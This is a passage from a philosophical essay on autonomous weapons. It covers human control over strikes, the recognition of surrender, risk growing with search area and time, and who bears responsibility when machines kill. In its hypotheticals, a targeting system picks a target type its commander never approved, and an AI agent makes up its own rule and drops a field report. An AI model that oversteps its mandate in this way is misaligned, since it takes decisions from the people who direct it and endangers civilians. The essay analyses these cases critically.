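Suppose the officer in version 3 approves every recommendation after glancing at the label. If the software had put the same label on the farmer's truck, she would have approved that strike too. Nothing about this truck affects her decision, so the strike depends on the classifier and its cut-off, much as a version 4 strike depends on the weapon's target profile. She may even contribute less than the officer in version 4, who had to plan the mission.

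Version 3 therefore covers a wide range of strikes, all with an officer in the loop. If the officer opens the video, sees launch tubes under the netting and would have refused if she had seen hay, the strike is close to version 2. If she has only a label and 20 seconds, it is close to version 4, although she could still veto the strike if something looked badly wrong. B.'s check was slightly more than this, since he would have stopped a strike on a woman.

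A defender of the human-centric view can use this to argue that the final approval is overrated. According to the officers, people made the most important decisions in Gaza. They decided who counted as an operative, where to set the cut-off, how many civilians they would kill for each junior militant and when to stop checking. One source recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. If these decisions were wrong, reviewing each name for longer might have saved some people but would not have changed the policy.

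Critics can interpret the same story as a loss of human control before the final step. The officer who added 1,200 people to the system made a serious decision, as he later recognized, but he made it about the list as a whole, without asking whether any one person on it was a fighter. Under the army's policy, nobody else had to ask either. A rule requiring a human signature on each strike wouldn't have changed this, because the strikes already had one. The signers lacked their own evidence, time to consider it, and permission to say no.

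I think both sides are right about the facts and disagree about whether judging a type of case is enough. It often is for a rocket launcher, because few civilian vehicles look like one up close. That approach is much less convincing for people. Human Rights Watch notes that the laws of war presume a person to be a civilian. A commander who accepts a list that is 90 percent right knows that about one name in ten belongs to a civilian. He has accepted an error rate without deciding whether any particular man is a fighter. The same objection would apply, without any AI, to an army that bombed every address on an informant's list after checking only that a man lived there.

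## Engagement: when the weapon chooses the individual target

That army knows which addresses it is going to bomb, but in version 4 of the launcher strike, nobody has a list of targets. In version 3 the officer could refuse to attack a particular truck, but now she chooses only a type of truck, an area and a two-hour period, and the weapon selects which truck it attacks, where and when.

The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

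### Drones that finish an attack without a link

Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many remotely piloted drones fail before they reach a target. One remedy is a drone that can complete the attack by itself.

Dozens of Ukrainian units fly a drone of this sort, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot steered the drone with a control stick and selected a target on his monitor, a dilapidated car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash showed that the drone had locked on. The pilot let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. In combat it would have carried an explosive.

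The pilot found the car, identified it and decided to attack it. The onboard computer ran only the end of the engagement phase, tracking the car and steering toward it over the last 500 meters. Under Scharre's account of autonomous weapons, this drone belongs with homing missiles because a person selected the specific target, so the strike is still version 1.

This practice is spreading fast. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026, and that a human still makes the decision to strike. It is harder to tell who chooses the target for Perennial Autonomy's Hornet, a loitering munition with a range of more than 200 kilometers. A defense source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, mostly with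 AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can detect, track and engage a target autonomously, but that doesn't show whether a person designated the target first.

A Russian drone that killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, carried out more of its attack without human control. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that its operators programmed it to fly to a particular gas station. It had no antenna, so nobody could contact it after launch. It kept on course by comparing landmarks with stored images of the terrain. Near the station, its software chose what to hit, most likely the propane tanks it had been trained to recognize. The drone instead struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there.

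The software therefore ran detection, identification and engagement, but only at a place that people had chosen. People picked the gas station, much as the gunners who fired a Sense and Destroy Armor round had picked a group of vehicles, and the software picked one propane tank there. Whether it "picked its own target" depends on which of these counts as the target. The reports don't trace the three deaths to a bad choice of target. People had sent the drone toward a gas station in a city, and it hit a wall on the way, as a piloted drone could have done.

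This account rests mainly on Ukrainian officials and specialists. They showed reporters the computers inside two similar drones, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out. The attack doesn't seem to have been isolated. According to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*, an adviser to Ukraine's president said in October that dozens of such drones were appearing every day around Zaporizhzhia.

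### Any launcher or this launcher

The officer in version 1 intends to destroy one particular launcher, while the officer in version 4 intends to destroy any launcher in the area during the next two hours. Someone might think the general intention is worse simply because it has no particular target.

Hospitals routinely rely on general intentions. A doctor may leave a standing order for nurses to give a drug to any patient whose fever passes 40 degrees. If the drug is right for everyone with such a fever, the order works as well as a prescription written at the bedside. But the order is wrong for a patient who is allergic to the drug. A doctor at the bedside might have asked about allergies, and a careful doctor would have written the exception into the order.

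The reasons for attacking the launcher are general too. It belongs to the enemy, it has been firing on a town, and destroying it will stop the rockets. If the same is true of every launcher in the area, the officer in version 4 has the same reasons as the officer in version 1, though she may never learn which launcher the weapon hit. She gives up a last chance for somebody to discover that this launcher was an exception. How much that matters depends on how likely exceptions are, so the difference is one of degree.

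The crew might still object that a killer should have a reason to kill these three people, not just people of their type. But suppose radar traces the rockets to a patch of woods, and an artillery battery shells the woods with no one watching. The gunners never see the truck, and nobody has chosen its crew as individuals. Anyone who thinks version 4 is wrong for this reason must think the shelling is wrong too.

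With artillery, the officer knows where and when the shells will land but not what they will hit, whereas with the searching weapon she knows what type of target it will attack but not where or when. This difference can favor the searching weapon, because a shell that lands in the woods kills a farmer as readily as a rocket crew, while a weapon that looks for launchers may pass over the farmer's truck. Kramer notes that some experts go further and argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because an ordinary shell falls without any check on what is below.

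But a shell lands a minute or two after the officer gives the order, so whatever she knew about the woods is very likely still true. The weapon in version 4 may strike almost two hours after she last considered the facts. The shelling would be comparable if the battery fired at unpredictable moments throughout the afternoon, with nobody checking whether a school bus had stopped under the trees. Few people would defend that, and critics would object to the age of the information rather than to machines.

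### Limits set before launch

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the disarmament group Article 36 with putting human control over individual attacks at the center of this debate. Nathan Wood, of the Hamburg University of Technology, thinks it is a mistake to demand such control. In *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), he argues that people can keep meaningful control of a weapon even when nobody can guide it or call it back.

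Wood argues that meaningful human control would be a ban in disguise if it required a person to control every individual attack as it happened. Armies would have to give up missile defenses that fire too fast for anyone to intervene, and perhaps any shell that splits into several warheads.

Wood's alternative is to control the weapon by limiting what it can do. Some limits are physical. A weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city 50 miles away, and one that carries a single grenade can't bring down a large building. The people who deploy it then choose where and when it operates. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or heavy farm machinery. Its users could keep it away from construction sites and farmland, or release it at night, when farmers are in bed but enemy tanks are still operating.

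They also decide what counts as a match. They can require that radar, sound and ground vibration all indicate a tank before the weapon fires, or raise the confidence level it needs. They can load a list of markings that identify what it must never attack. Each of these choices removes some possible outcomes. Wood holds that the weapon extends its users' will if they understand it well enough to foresee the remaining outcomes. A combatant who wants to destroy every armored vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do so has willed each of those attacks, even without knowing how many vehicles are there.

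Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop," in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop," in which the weapon carries them out. Only the policy loop needs a person in it. This resembles Deveraux's wider loop, but Wood's standard is stricter because people can fail to meet it. Besides launching the weapon, the user must be competent, and precautions must be more extensive the farther the weapon travels or the longer it searches. Wood also excludes weapons that go on learning in the field, since nobody could foresee what they would do.

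Wood argues that decision-support software (version 3) often leads people to offload their will. The software makes its recommendation first, the person comes to trust it more than herself, and she ends up approving whatever it recommends. The user of an autonomous weapon, by contrast, has to think through the whole engagement in advance. Wood concludes that there is "a difference in kind" between using a will-offloading decision-support system and using a will-extending weapon. On this view, B., who spent 20 seconds on each target, had less control than an officer who carefully plans a version 4 strike, even though B. approved every name.

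That is a fair comparison between those two people, but it doesn't separate version 3 from version 4. Wood accepts that some decision-support systems don't cause people to offload their will, depending on design and training. Conversely, if software suggests the area, the hours and the target profile for an autonomous weapon, and a tired officer accepts all three and launches it, she has offloaded her will as completely as B. did. Wood's distinction therefore depends on how people use a machine, and careless users can offload their will in either version.

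Planning also can't fully replace a decision made at the time. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) considers whether people could authorize a weapon's later actions through a contract made beforehand. Patients do something similar when they write instructions for their care in case they fall unconscious. But a doctor reads those instructions at the bedside and judges whether this is the situation the patient had in mind, while in version 4 nobody makes that judgment for the officer.

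### When the facts change after launch

Suppose the weapon has been searching for an hour when a bus breaks down beside the launcher. Wood's limits can help protect the passengers. The officer could have chosen a time when few buses run, or set the weapon to hold fire if it detects another vehicle within 50 meters of its target. But such a rule applies regardless of what the launcher is doing. An attack might be proportionate despite the danger to the passengers if the launcher is about to fire on the town again, but it can wait if the launcher has run out of rockets. Planners could write a rule for each case, provided they thought of it and the weapon could tell the cases apart.

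Now suppose the crew see a drone overhead, climb down from the truck and raise their hands. Article 41 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender," as long as that person doesn't keep fighting or try to escape. It gives the same protection to soldiers too badly wounded to defend themselves. In both cases, the protection applies if the attacker should recognize that the person is out of the fight, even if he doesn't.

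The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who helped draw the minotaur comparison, thinks surrender is an especially hard problem for these weapons. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, points out that surrender saves lives on both sides, because the winners would also lose soldiers if the fighting went on. He argues that machines may fail to recognize it because telling that a soldier has dropped his weapon, left cover and put his hands up is harder than picking him out. The signals also depend on context, so the machine may have to interpret what people intend.

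Sparrow expected these difficulties to last for perhaps several decades, though he saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't overcome them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that the law requires a clear signal and attackers don't have to guess at hidden intentions. It adds that machines can reliably recognize visible signs like raised hands and weapons on the ground, and that some existing platforms already look for them. If that is right, Sparrow's worry about perception is becoming outdated, and his worry about context applies mainly to unclear cases.

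But better recognition wouldn't save this crew. The officer gave the weapon a profile of a truck, and a truck looks the same whether the men beside it are loading rockets or holding up their hands. A weapon could recognize surrender in a test and still kill them, because nobody set it to look at people. Its designers would have to add that check and decide what the weapon does when it detects a surrender, since it can't take prisoners and the crew might start the engine as soon as it left.

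Wounds are harder to detect than raised hands. An earlier shell might have left the launcher intact but knocked the crew unconscious in the cab. *Bombs, Bots* compares infantry clearing a trench with a helicopter crew or gunners firing from a distance. The infantry can see and hear who has stopped fighting, so the law requires them to hold fire. Remote attackers are judged by the information reasonably available to them, so they aren't required to recognize wounds they can't see. A weapon isn't illegal just because its user can't tell whether an enemy is wounded.

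This is a good defense of artillery, but if armies may choose how much to know, an officer who sends soldiers has to spare a wounded crew, while an officer who sends a weapon that can't detect wounds seems to have no such duty. *Bombs, Bots* partly avoids this problem by requiring that attackers either be able to recognize an incapacitated enemy or limit their attacks to enemies who clearly aren't incapacitated. It's hard to see how unobserved artillery could meet that requirement. The defense is also weaker for a drone with a camera. If the camera recorded three men with their hands up and the army had chosen not to transmit the video, the information was available to the army in a way that it never is to a gunner.

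Sparrow concedes that a weapon's inability to recognize surrender doesn't rule it out if its targets have little opportunity to surrender between launch and impact. He compares this to keeping the weapon on a tight leash. A weapon on a long leash, with hours to search on its own, remains controversial until it can recognize surrender reliably.

He also considers confining these weapons to certain kinds of warfare, but doubts that this would entirely solve the problem. He accepts that a weapon hunting submarines is very unlikely to mistake a civilian vessel for its target, and that air combat often puts no civilians at risk. Surrender is rare in these settings, but possible. *Bombs, Bots* notes that a ship can lower its flag and an aircraft can waggle its wings. A weapon that only matches engine noise will not detect either signal.

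Wood would compare the dead crew to people caught by a grenade. A soldier who throws one into a building that enemies are firing from knows that civilians might be inside. If they are, he has had bad luck, but nobody would say he had lost control of the grenade. Wood adds that people never fully control outcomes, because circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air.

The comparison works for control of the weapon but less well for judgment. A grenade explodes within seconds, so the soldier would have almost no time to use anything he learned after throwing it. The officer could learn a great deal in two hours. If a scout reported by radio that the crew had surrendered, she would want to call off the attack but couldn't. The strike would follow her instructions exactly, even though she now opposed it. Wood can reply, correctly, that she accepted this risk at launch, but accepting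 the risk that a crew might surrender isn't the same as deciding to kill a crew that has surrendered. A link that let her stop the weapon would remove much of the problem, as long as it wasn't jammed.

### Area, time and what the commander knows

A hypothetical calculation shows how these risks grow. Count the civilian objects that resemble rocket launchers, such as crane trucks, and suppose the weapon examines each one that appears in its area. Then

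expected wrong attacks = area × time × rate at which similar civilian objects appear × chance of misidentification.

Suppose 0.01 such objects appear per square kilometer per hour, and the weapon mistakes 2 percent of them for launchers. If it searches 2 square kilometers for half an hour, the expected number of wrong attacks is 2 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or one wrong attack in every 5,000 missions. If it searches 500 square kilometers for 48 hours, the expected number is 500 × 48 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 4.8. This assumes a group of weapons with enough munitions to attack everything they misidentify. A single munition could make only one wrong attack, but the chance that it would do so is over 99 percent, unless it hit a real launcher first.

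These numbers are invented, and 2 percent may be too optimistic. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, has said that automatic target recognition in Russian drones still produces a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

The same assumptions can be used to estimate roughly what the commander knows. Suppose she surveys the whole area just before launch and finds no civilian objects that resemble launchers. If such objects arrive at random, the chance that none has appeared by the end of the mission is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of arrivals.

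| Area | Time | Similar civilian objects expected | Chance that none appears | Expected wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km² | 30 minutes | 0.01 | 99% | 0.0002 |
| 10 km² | 2 hours | 0.2 | 82% | 0.004 |
| 50 km² | 6 hours | 3 | 5% | 0.06 |
| 500 km² | 48 hours | 240 | Practically zero | 4.8 |

The risk and the commander's knowledge both change gradually. The chance that her survey still holds falls below one half when the weapon searches about 35 square kilometers for two hours, but a strike at 34 square kilometers is not a different kind of act from one at 36. The Pentagon leaders who rejected a launcher-hunting submunition after the Gulf War were worried about this kind of growth in risk, and they could reject the weapon without drawing a moral boundary.

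Her knowledge disappears long before the risk becomes large, though. In the six-hour mission, her survey is almost certainly out of date by the end, yet she can expect only about one wrong attack in 17 such missions. Engineers could also reduce the risk without telling her anything more. If they cut the misidentification rate from 2 percent to 0.001 percent, the largest mission would produce 0.0024 expected wrong attacks, fewer than the 10-square-kilometer mission in the table. She would still know nothing about the 240 civilian objects that passed under the weapon.

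This improvement separates two objections that usually come together. Someone who opposes the 48-hour mission because it will kill civilians by mistake should accept it once the classifier is that good, and should prefer it to a human crew that makes more mistakes. For that person the difference was always one of degree. Someone who still objects must believe that a person ought to judge the circumstances of each attack, even if doing so would hardly ever change the result. In the half-hour mission, the officer has made something close to such a judgment, because the circumstances she considered will probably still hold. In the 48-hour mission, she has judged only a rule and its error rate. If the lack of a judgment about the attack is a reason against killing, it applies only to the long mission, though there is no sharp boundary between the long and short missions, as with the sedated patient's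 consent.

A legal limit on area and hours could be useful to an army, but it would only approximate that boundary. In a desert where no civilian vehicle ever appears, the officer's survey is as good after 48 hours as it was at launch, but on a busy road it may be out of date in a minute. The calculation also leaves out surrender. A launcher whose crew has surrendered is still a launcher, so even a weapon with a perfect classifier would attack it and record a correct identification.

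## Whether responsibility is lost as phases are handed over

Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that, with some weapons, nobody can justly be held responsible when they kill a crew who have raised their hands. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. A launcher-hunting drone might fail to notice a surrender, but this aircraft recognizes it and attacks anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime.

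### Sparrow's argument

1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes, above all the deaths of civilians.
2. The programmers can't fairly bear responsibility for what an autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. The commander who sent the weapon can't fairly bear it either.
4. The machine can't bear responsibility at all.
5. Such a weapon can therefore kill people without anyone being responsible, so it is wrong to use it.

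Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a wrongful harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Sparrow defends step 1 partly as a matter of respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill an enemy, he writes, we treat that enemy "like vermin." The dead person's family is also entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. Another reason is practical, since nobody can prosecute a war crime without a defendant.

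The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took on that risk. If the weapon learns from experience, it may also do things the programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow thinks blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

He accepts that an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land off target. The same would be true of an autonomous weapon that was merely unreliable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and she could be punished for a choice she didn't control.

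Holding the machine responsible would require being able to punish it. Damaging a robot is punishment only if the robot suffers in a way that would make people sorry if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would just put a different person at risk.

If Sparrow is right, AI-run killing differs in kind from human-directed killing because there is someone to blame when a soldier shoots a prisoner but no one to blame when a machine does. That would remain an objection even if machines killed far fewer prisoners than soldiers do.

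Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than it may seem to. He thought the autonomous weapons of 2007, such as cruise missiles, were morally similar to other long-range weapons. The machine he worries about has something like beliefs, desires and values, and can revise its beliefs. The weapon in version 4 only compares what it senses with a target profile, so his argument may not apply to it. He also accepts that any war includes some deaths for which nobody is responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically cause such deaths. He counts anti-personnel mines among those weapons, and mines have no AI. So even on his view, the moral boundary doesn't exactly match the one between human-directed and AI-run killing.

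### Robillard's dilemma

The philosopher Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) that Sparrow's machine, a weapon that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them, is impossible. In his view, a weapon either is a moral agent or isn't.

If an autonomous weapon is not a genuine agent, the people who built and used it are responsible for the harm it causes to the extent that they knew or should have known about that harm and could have acted differently. If no reasonable person could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any unforeseeable equipment failure, and nobody is to blame. Robillard sees nothing morally troubling about that.

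If the weapon is an agent that can guide itself by moral reasons, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, as a person in its place would. It may also have rights or interests, so switching it off, reprogramming it or making it fight our wars could seriously wrong it.

Robillard favors the first possibility. He would treat the weapon as an institution, a set of decision procedures that people put into software but could have given to office workers. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, a blog post based on the article, he warns that talk of a gap is itself dangerous because it lets designers and commanders stop asking whether they were at fault.

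Sparrow's best reply is that children fall between Robillard's two possibilities. A child soldier makes real decisions, which his commander doesn't fully control, but the child doesn't understand them well enough to deserve an adult's punishment. Sparrow expects machines to remain in this middle ground for the foreseeable future.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that the middle ground exists. Their example is two ten-year-old boys who murdered a toddler in England in 1993. If the boys' parents couldn't have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for it. But they deny that this helps Sparrow. Adults who arm children are responsible for the killings that follow, because it is negligent to give a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it. They argue that the same applies to a commander who deploys a machine that isn't competent.

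This is a better answer to Sparrow than Robillard's dilemma, because it works even if machines are something between tools and agents. But it requires that the commander could have known the machine's limits. If the aircraft had passed every reasonable test before it bombed the prisoners, she wasn't negligent, and the responsibility gap remains unless, like Robillard, we call the bombing an accident.

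### Real but untraceable, or spread too thin

Even if Robillard is right that responsibility always stays with people, investigators may be unable to find them. A reader who commented on his post allowed that there may be no gap in responsibility in principle but warned of one in practice. Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* raises the concern that reliance on algorithms will make it harder to trace a violation back to humans. Joseph Chapa, the critic of loop vocabulary, told a congressional hearing that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex AI system produced a recommendation, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

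Müller expects machines to make investigations easier, because they can store a full record of their actions and the instructions they received before a mission. Human soldiers may forget or lie. Investigators often need to know what a person saw and did before they can blame them. A record could show that an officer saw a classifier's score of 0.87 for a truck, had the video available and didn't open it, even if it didn't show why the classifier gave that score.

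Investigators may also identify everyone involved and still find nobody to blame for the whole harm. Officials who worked on the Pentagon's inquiry into the school strike in Minab told the Los Angeles Times that it resulted from an accumulation of smaller decisions rather than one catastrophic one. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials had blamed humans rather than AI, but they meant the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Each of those people could have been slightly careless, or not careless at all, with no single mistake bad enough to account for more than 150 deaths.

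Groups had trouble assigning responsibility long before AI. Suppose three officers may order a strike only if a truck is a launcher and the road is clear, and they decide each question by majority vote. Ann thinks the truck is a launcher but the road isn't clear, Ben thinks the opposite on both, and Cara answers yes to both. Each question passes two to one, so the strike goes ahead although two of the three officers think it shouldn't. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a proof by Braham and van Hees about decisions of this type. They show that a procedure can avoid both gaps in responsibility and fragmented responsibility only if one person determines the group's decision. Deciding together therefore leaves some responsibility missing or fragmented, and adding software makes this worse by degrees.

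"Responsibility" can mean several things, and one can be missing while another is present. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes four responsibility gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain to others why they made a decision. In a public accountability gap, citizens get no explanation from their institutions. In an active responsibility gap, nobody is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm.

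Minab has produced a gap in public accountability. According to the Los Angeles Times, some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, but in July President Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. The United Nations mission's war crime finding, as reported in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, is about the United States as a state, so it leaves open which people deserve blame. When a government doesn't publish what it knows, it can look as though no one is responsible even when someone is.

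### Bridges, medicines and weapons

Simpson and Müller also argue that some blameless deaths are acceptable. Their main example is a bridge built for vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, she is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make the bridge withstand such a flood would have done more good elsewhere.

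Medicines are similar. Suppose regulators allow an antimalarial drug to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000. If the drug stays within that limit and is valuable overall, the company did nothing wrong by selling it, though it may owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates.

In Müller's account, regulators would decide how reliably a weapon must spare civilians, engineers would build it to that standard, and commanders would use it only within its limits. Anyone who failed at their task would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their job and the weapon still attacked, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, nobody would be to blame. Müller adds that a technology would be unacceptable if it systematically or even frequently caused deaths for which no one was responsible.

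Drivers choose to cross a bridge and benefit from it, while civilians on the enemy's side never agreed to the weapon. Simpson and Müller take this difference seriously. They discuss 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 deaths. Another leaves only 11 but makes the risk five times higher for a million people. This seems unfair to that million, even though it saves more lives.

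Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons needn't be unfair in this way. If a weapon is less likely than human soldiers to kill civilians wrongly, the enemy's civilians are also safer, even if the army's own soldiers gain more. They therefore require that the weapon put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows.

This argument holds only if the human force would have fought anyway. An army might send a machine on an attack it would never have risked soldiers on, and nearby civilians would then be in more danger. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that these weapons might make states too willing to go to war, but they treat this as a separate objection.

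A weapon, unlike a bridge, is meant to kill, but this matters less to blame than it might seem. If a soldier deliberately shoots a man he has carefully but wrongly identified as an enemy, we may excuse him for killing a civilian because he took due care. The same excuse can cover people who send a carefully tested weapon.

People who kill deliberately have to explain themselves even if they did everything right, as a police officer does after shooting someone. An engineer has to do so only when a bridge falls down. Sparrow's first step also covers both lawful and wrongful killings, so it isn't enough to show that nobody deserves blame. In version 4, the officer can at least explain that she sent a weapon to destroy launchers because they were firing on a town.

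### Commanders and the people nearest the machine

Armies already have a system for assigning responsibility for killings that a commander didn't personally choose. Schieman argues in *The Soldier's Share* that autonomous weapons are sophisticated tools and that this system can cover them. Soldiers kill on behalf of a political community, so they always share responsibility with the people who direct them.

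Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier who, with others from his platoon, raped and murdered a 14-year-old Iraqi girl and killed her family. Green was guilty, but Schieman also blames Green's superiors. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and the army kept him on duty. Schieman thinks a commander who sends out a weapon that can't kill discriminately fails in the same way.

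The law similarly holds commanders responsible for some crimes by their subordinates. After the Second World War, the Allies executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to prevent atrocities by his troops. Under the resulting standard, commanders can be liable for crimes they should have known about. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also makes superiors liable if they had information that should have warned them of a subordinate's crime and didn't take all feasible measures to stop it.

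But this rule concerns subordinates who commit crimes, and a machine can't commit one because, as *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out, it can't form criminal intent. Because time passes between the order and the attack, a commander may also claim she didn't know what the system would do. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a machine carries out the attack. Prosecutors could still charge an officer for her own decision to launch, but they would have to prove she was at fault.

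Sparrow objected that blaming the commander might be unfair. Schieman replies "so much the worse for fairness," since command has always been a heavy burden. But while it is fair to blame a commander for a risk she should have known about, punishing her when she took every reasonable precaution only gives the public someone to punish. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance, as if signing a "blank check." This would be fairer, because the person agreed to it. A general who signed could owe the victims an apology or have to resign, but signing wouldn't make him guilty of anything.

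Blame can also fall on someone with too little power. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), who studies how people work with automated systems, calls such a person a moral crumple zone. She describes how the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

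Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged it. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The operators did make mistakes, but the coverage overstated how much control they had.

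The officer in version 3 could easily become a moral crumple zone, especially if she has only seconds for each approval. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that American law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but doesn't explicitly limit where AI may be used in the kill chain. An army can therefore give most of the work to software and leave the blame with the officer. A crumple zone is nearly the opposite of Sparrow's gap, because the wrong person takes the blame rather than nobody.

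### The five versions after a wrongful death

Suppose the truck in the woods is the farmer's. It is carrying irrigation pipes under a net, and the strike kills him. Responsibility for his death depends on who could have foreseen the mistake and who could have prevented it.

| Version | Who could have foreseen it | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The analyst and her colleague | The analyst, her colleague or the officer, by checking further |
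| 2 | The analyst, unless the software hid the patrol's report | The same people, and whoever let the software drop reports |
| 3 | The officer, if she had time and evidence; otherwise the people who knew the error rate | The officer, by refusing; her commanders, by allowing more time |
| 4 | The officer and the engineers, but only as a type of mistake | The officer before launch, and afterward only if she could call the weapon off |
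| 5 | Perhaps nobody, except as a general risk | The commander, by limiting the system or leaving it off; whoever approved it |

In version 1, the people responsible are easy to find. An analyst looked at pipes and concluded that they were launch tubes. If she ignored the patrol's report about the farmer, she is to blame. If there was no report and the pipes looked exactly like launch tubes, perhaps nobody is. A wrongful death can therefore be nobody's fault even without AI.

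The analyst in version 2 makes the same judgment and is just as responsible for it. But if the software left out the patrol's report, she couldn't know what it contained. Part of the responsibility then belongs to whoever decided the software could leave out such reports, or to whoever fielded an AI agent that made up its own rule.

More people share responsibility in version 3. An officer who could have watched the video and didn't bother is to blame. If her commanders gave her 20 seconds and told her to trust the label, most of the blame belongs to them and to anyone who knew how often the classifier was wrong and kept quiet.

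Nobody in version 4 could have foreseen that this farmer would die. But the officer could have known that farmers there carry pipes, and she could have chosen a smaller area or a weapon she could call off. If she was reckless, she is responsible for the farmer's death and not only for taking a risk, just as we hold a driver who races through a village at night responsible for the death of someone he didn't choose to hit. If she planned carefully and the weapon was very reliable, she may be as blameless as the careful analyst in version 1.

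In version 5 the commander asked only for an end to the rocket fire. Suppose the system concludes that the enemy makes rockets from metal pipes and begins destroying any truck that carries pipes. The commander never approved pipe trucks as targets, and the engineers may have been unable to predict that the system would choose them. But they could all have foreseen that a system free to choose its own types of target might choose a terrible one. Schieman thinks commanders should give a machine less freedom than it seems able to handle, and by that standard the commander is to blame for switching this one on without limits.

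Responsibility therefore diminishes and shifts to earlier decisions as AI takes over more phases, but no single handover ends it. It could disappear in version 5 if the system had worked well for years and everyone had good reason to trust it. The more reliable the machine became, the harder it would be to blame anyone for its rare wrongful killings.

Trusted soldiers can also do terrible things without warning. If one of them murders a prisoner, his commander may be blameless, but the soldier is guilty. If the system in version 5 kills a prisoner, there may be nobody who is guilty. This possibility is what remains of Sparrow's argument. It would be a difference of kind if the machine's act were a murder, but if the machine is only a tool, as Robillard and Schieman think, the killing was an accident.

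A gap in explanation can appear sooner, even when nobody deserves blame. In version 1, the analyst can tell the farmer's family why she mistook the pipes for launch tubes. In version 5, investigators might recover every piece of data the system used and still find no person who had a reason to kill the farmer.

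## Whether being killed by a machine's decision is a distinct wrong

The farmer's death was a mistake, so anyone can object to it without having a view about machines. The rocket crew are a harder case, because they are enemy soldiers and the strike kills nobody else. If killing them in version 4 is wrong in a way that killing them in version 1 is not, the reason can't be the weapon's error rate or the difficulty of finding someone to blame.

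Several philosophers think being killed by a machine's decision is a distinct wrong, but they disagree about what makes it one. It could be that the machine doesn't act for reasons, that the killing disrespects the dead, that it breaks an agreement between enemies, or that nobody was in a position to refuse. Any of these objections would make AI-run killing different in kind if it didn't apply when people do the killing. It therefore matters which of the five versions each objection first applies to, and whether it also applies to artillery, mines and aerial bombing.

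### Killing without reasons

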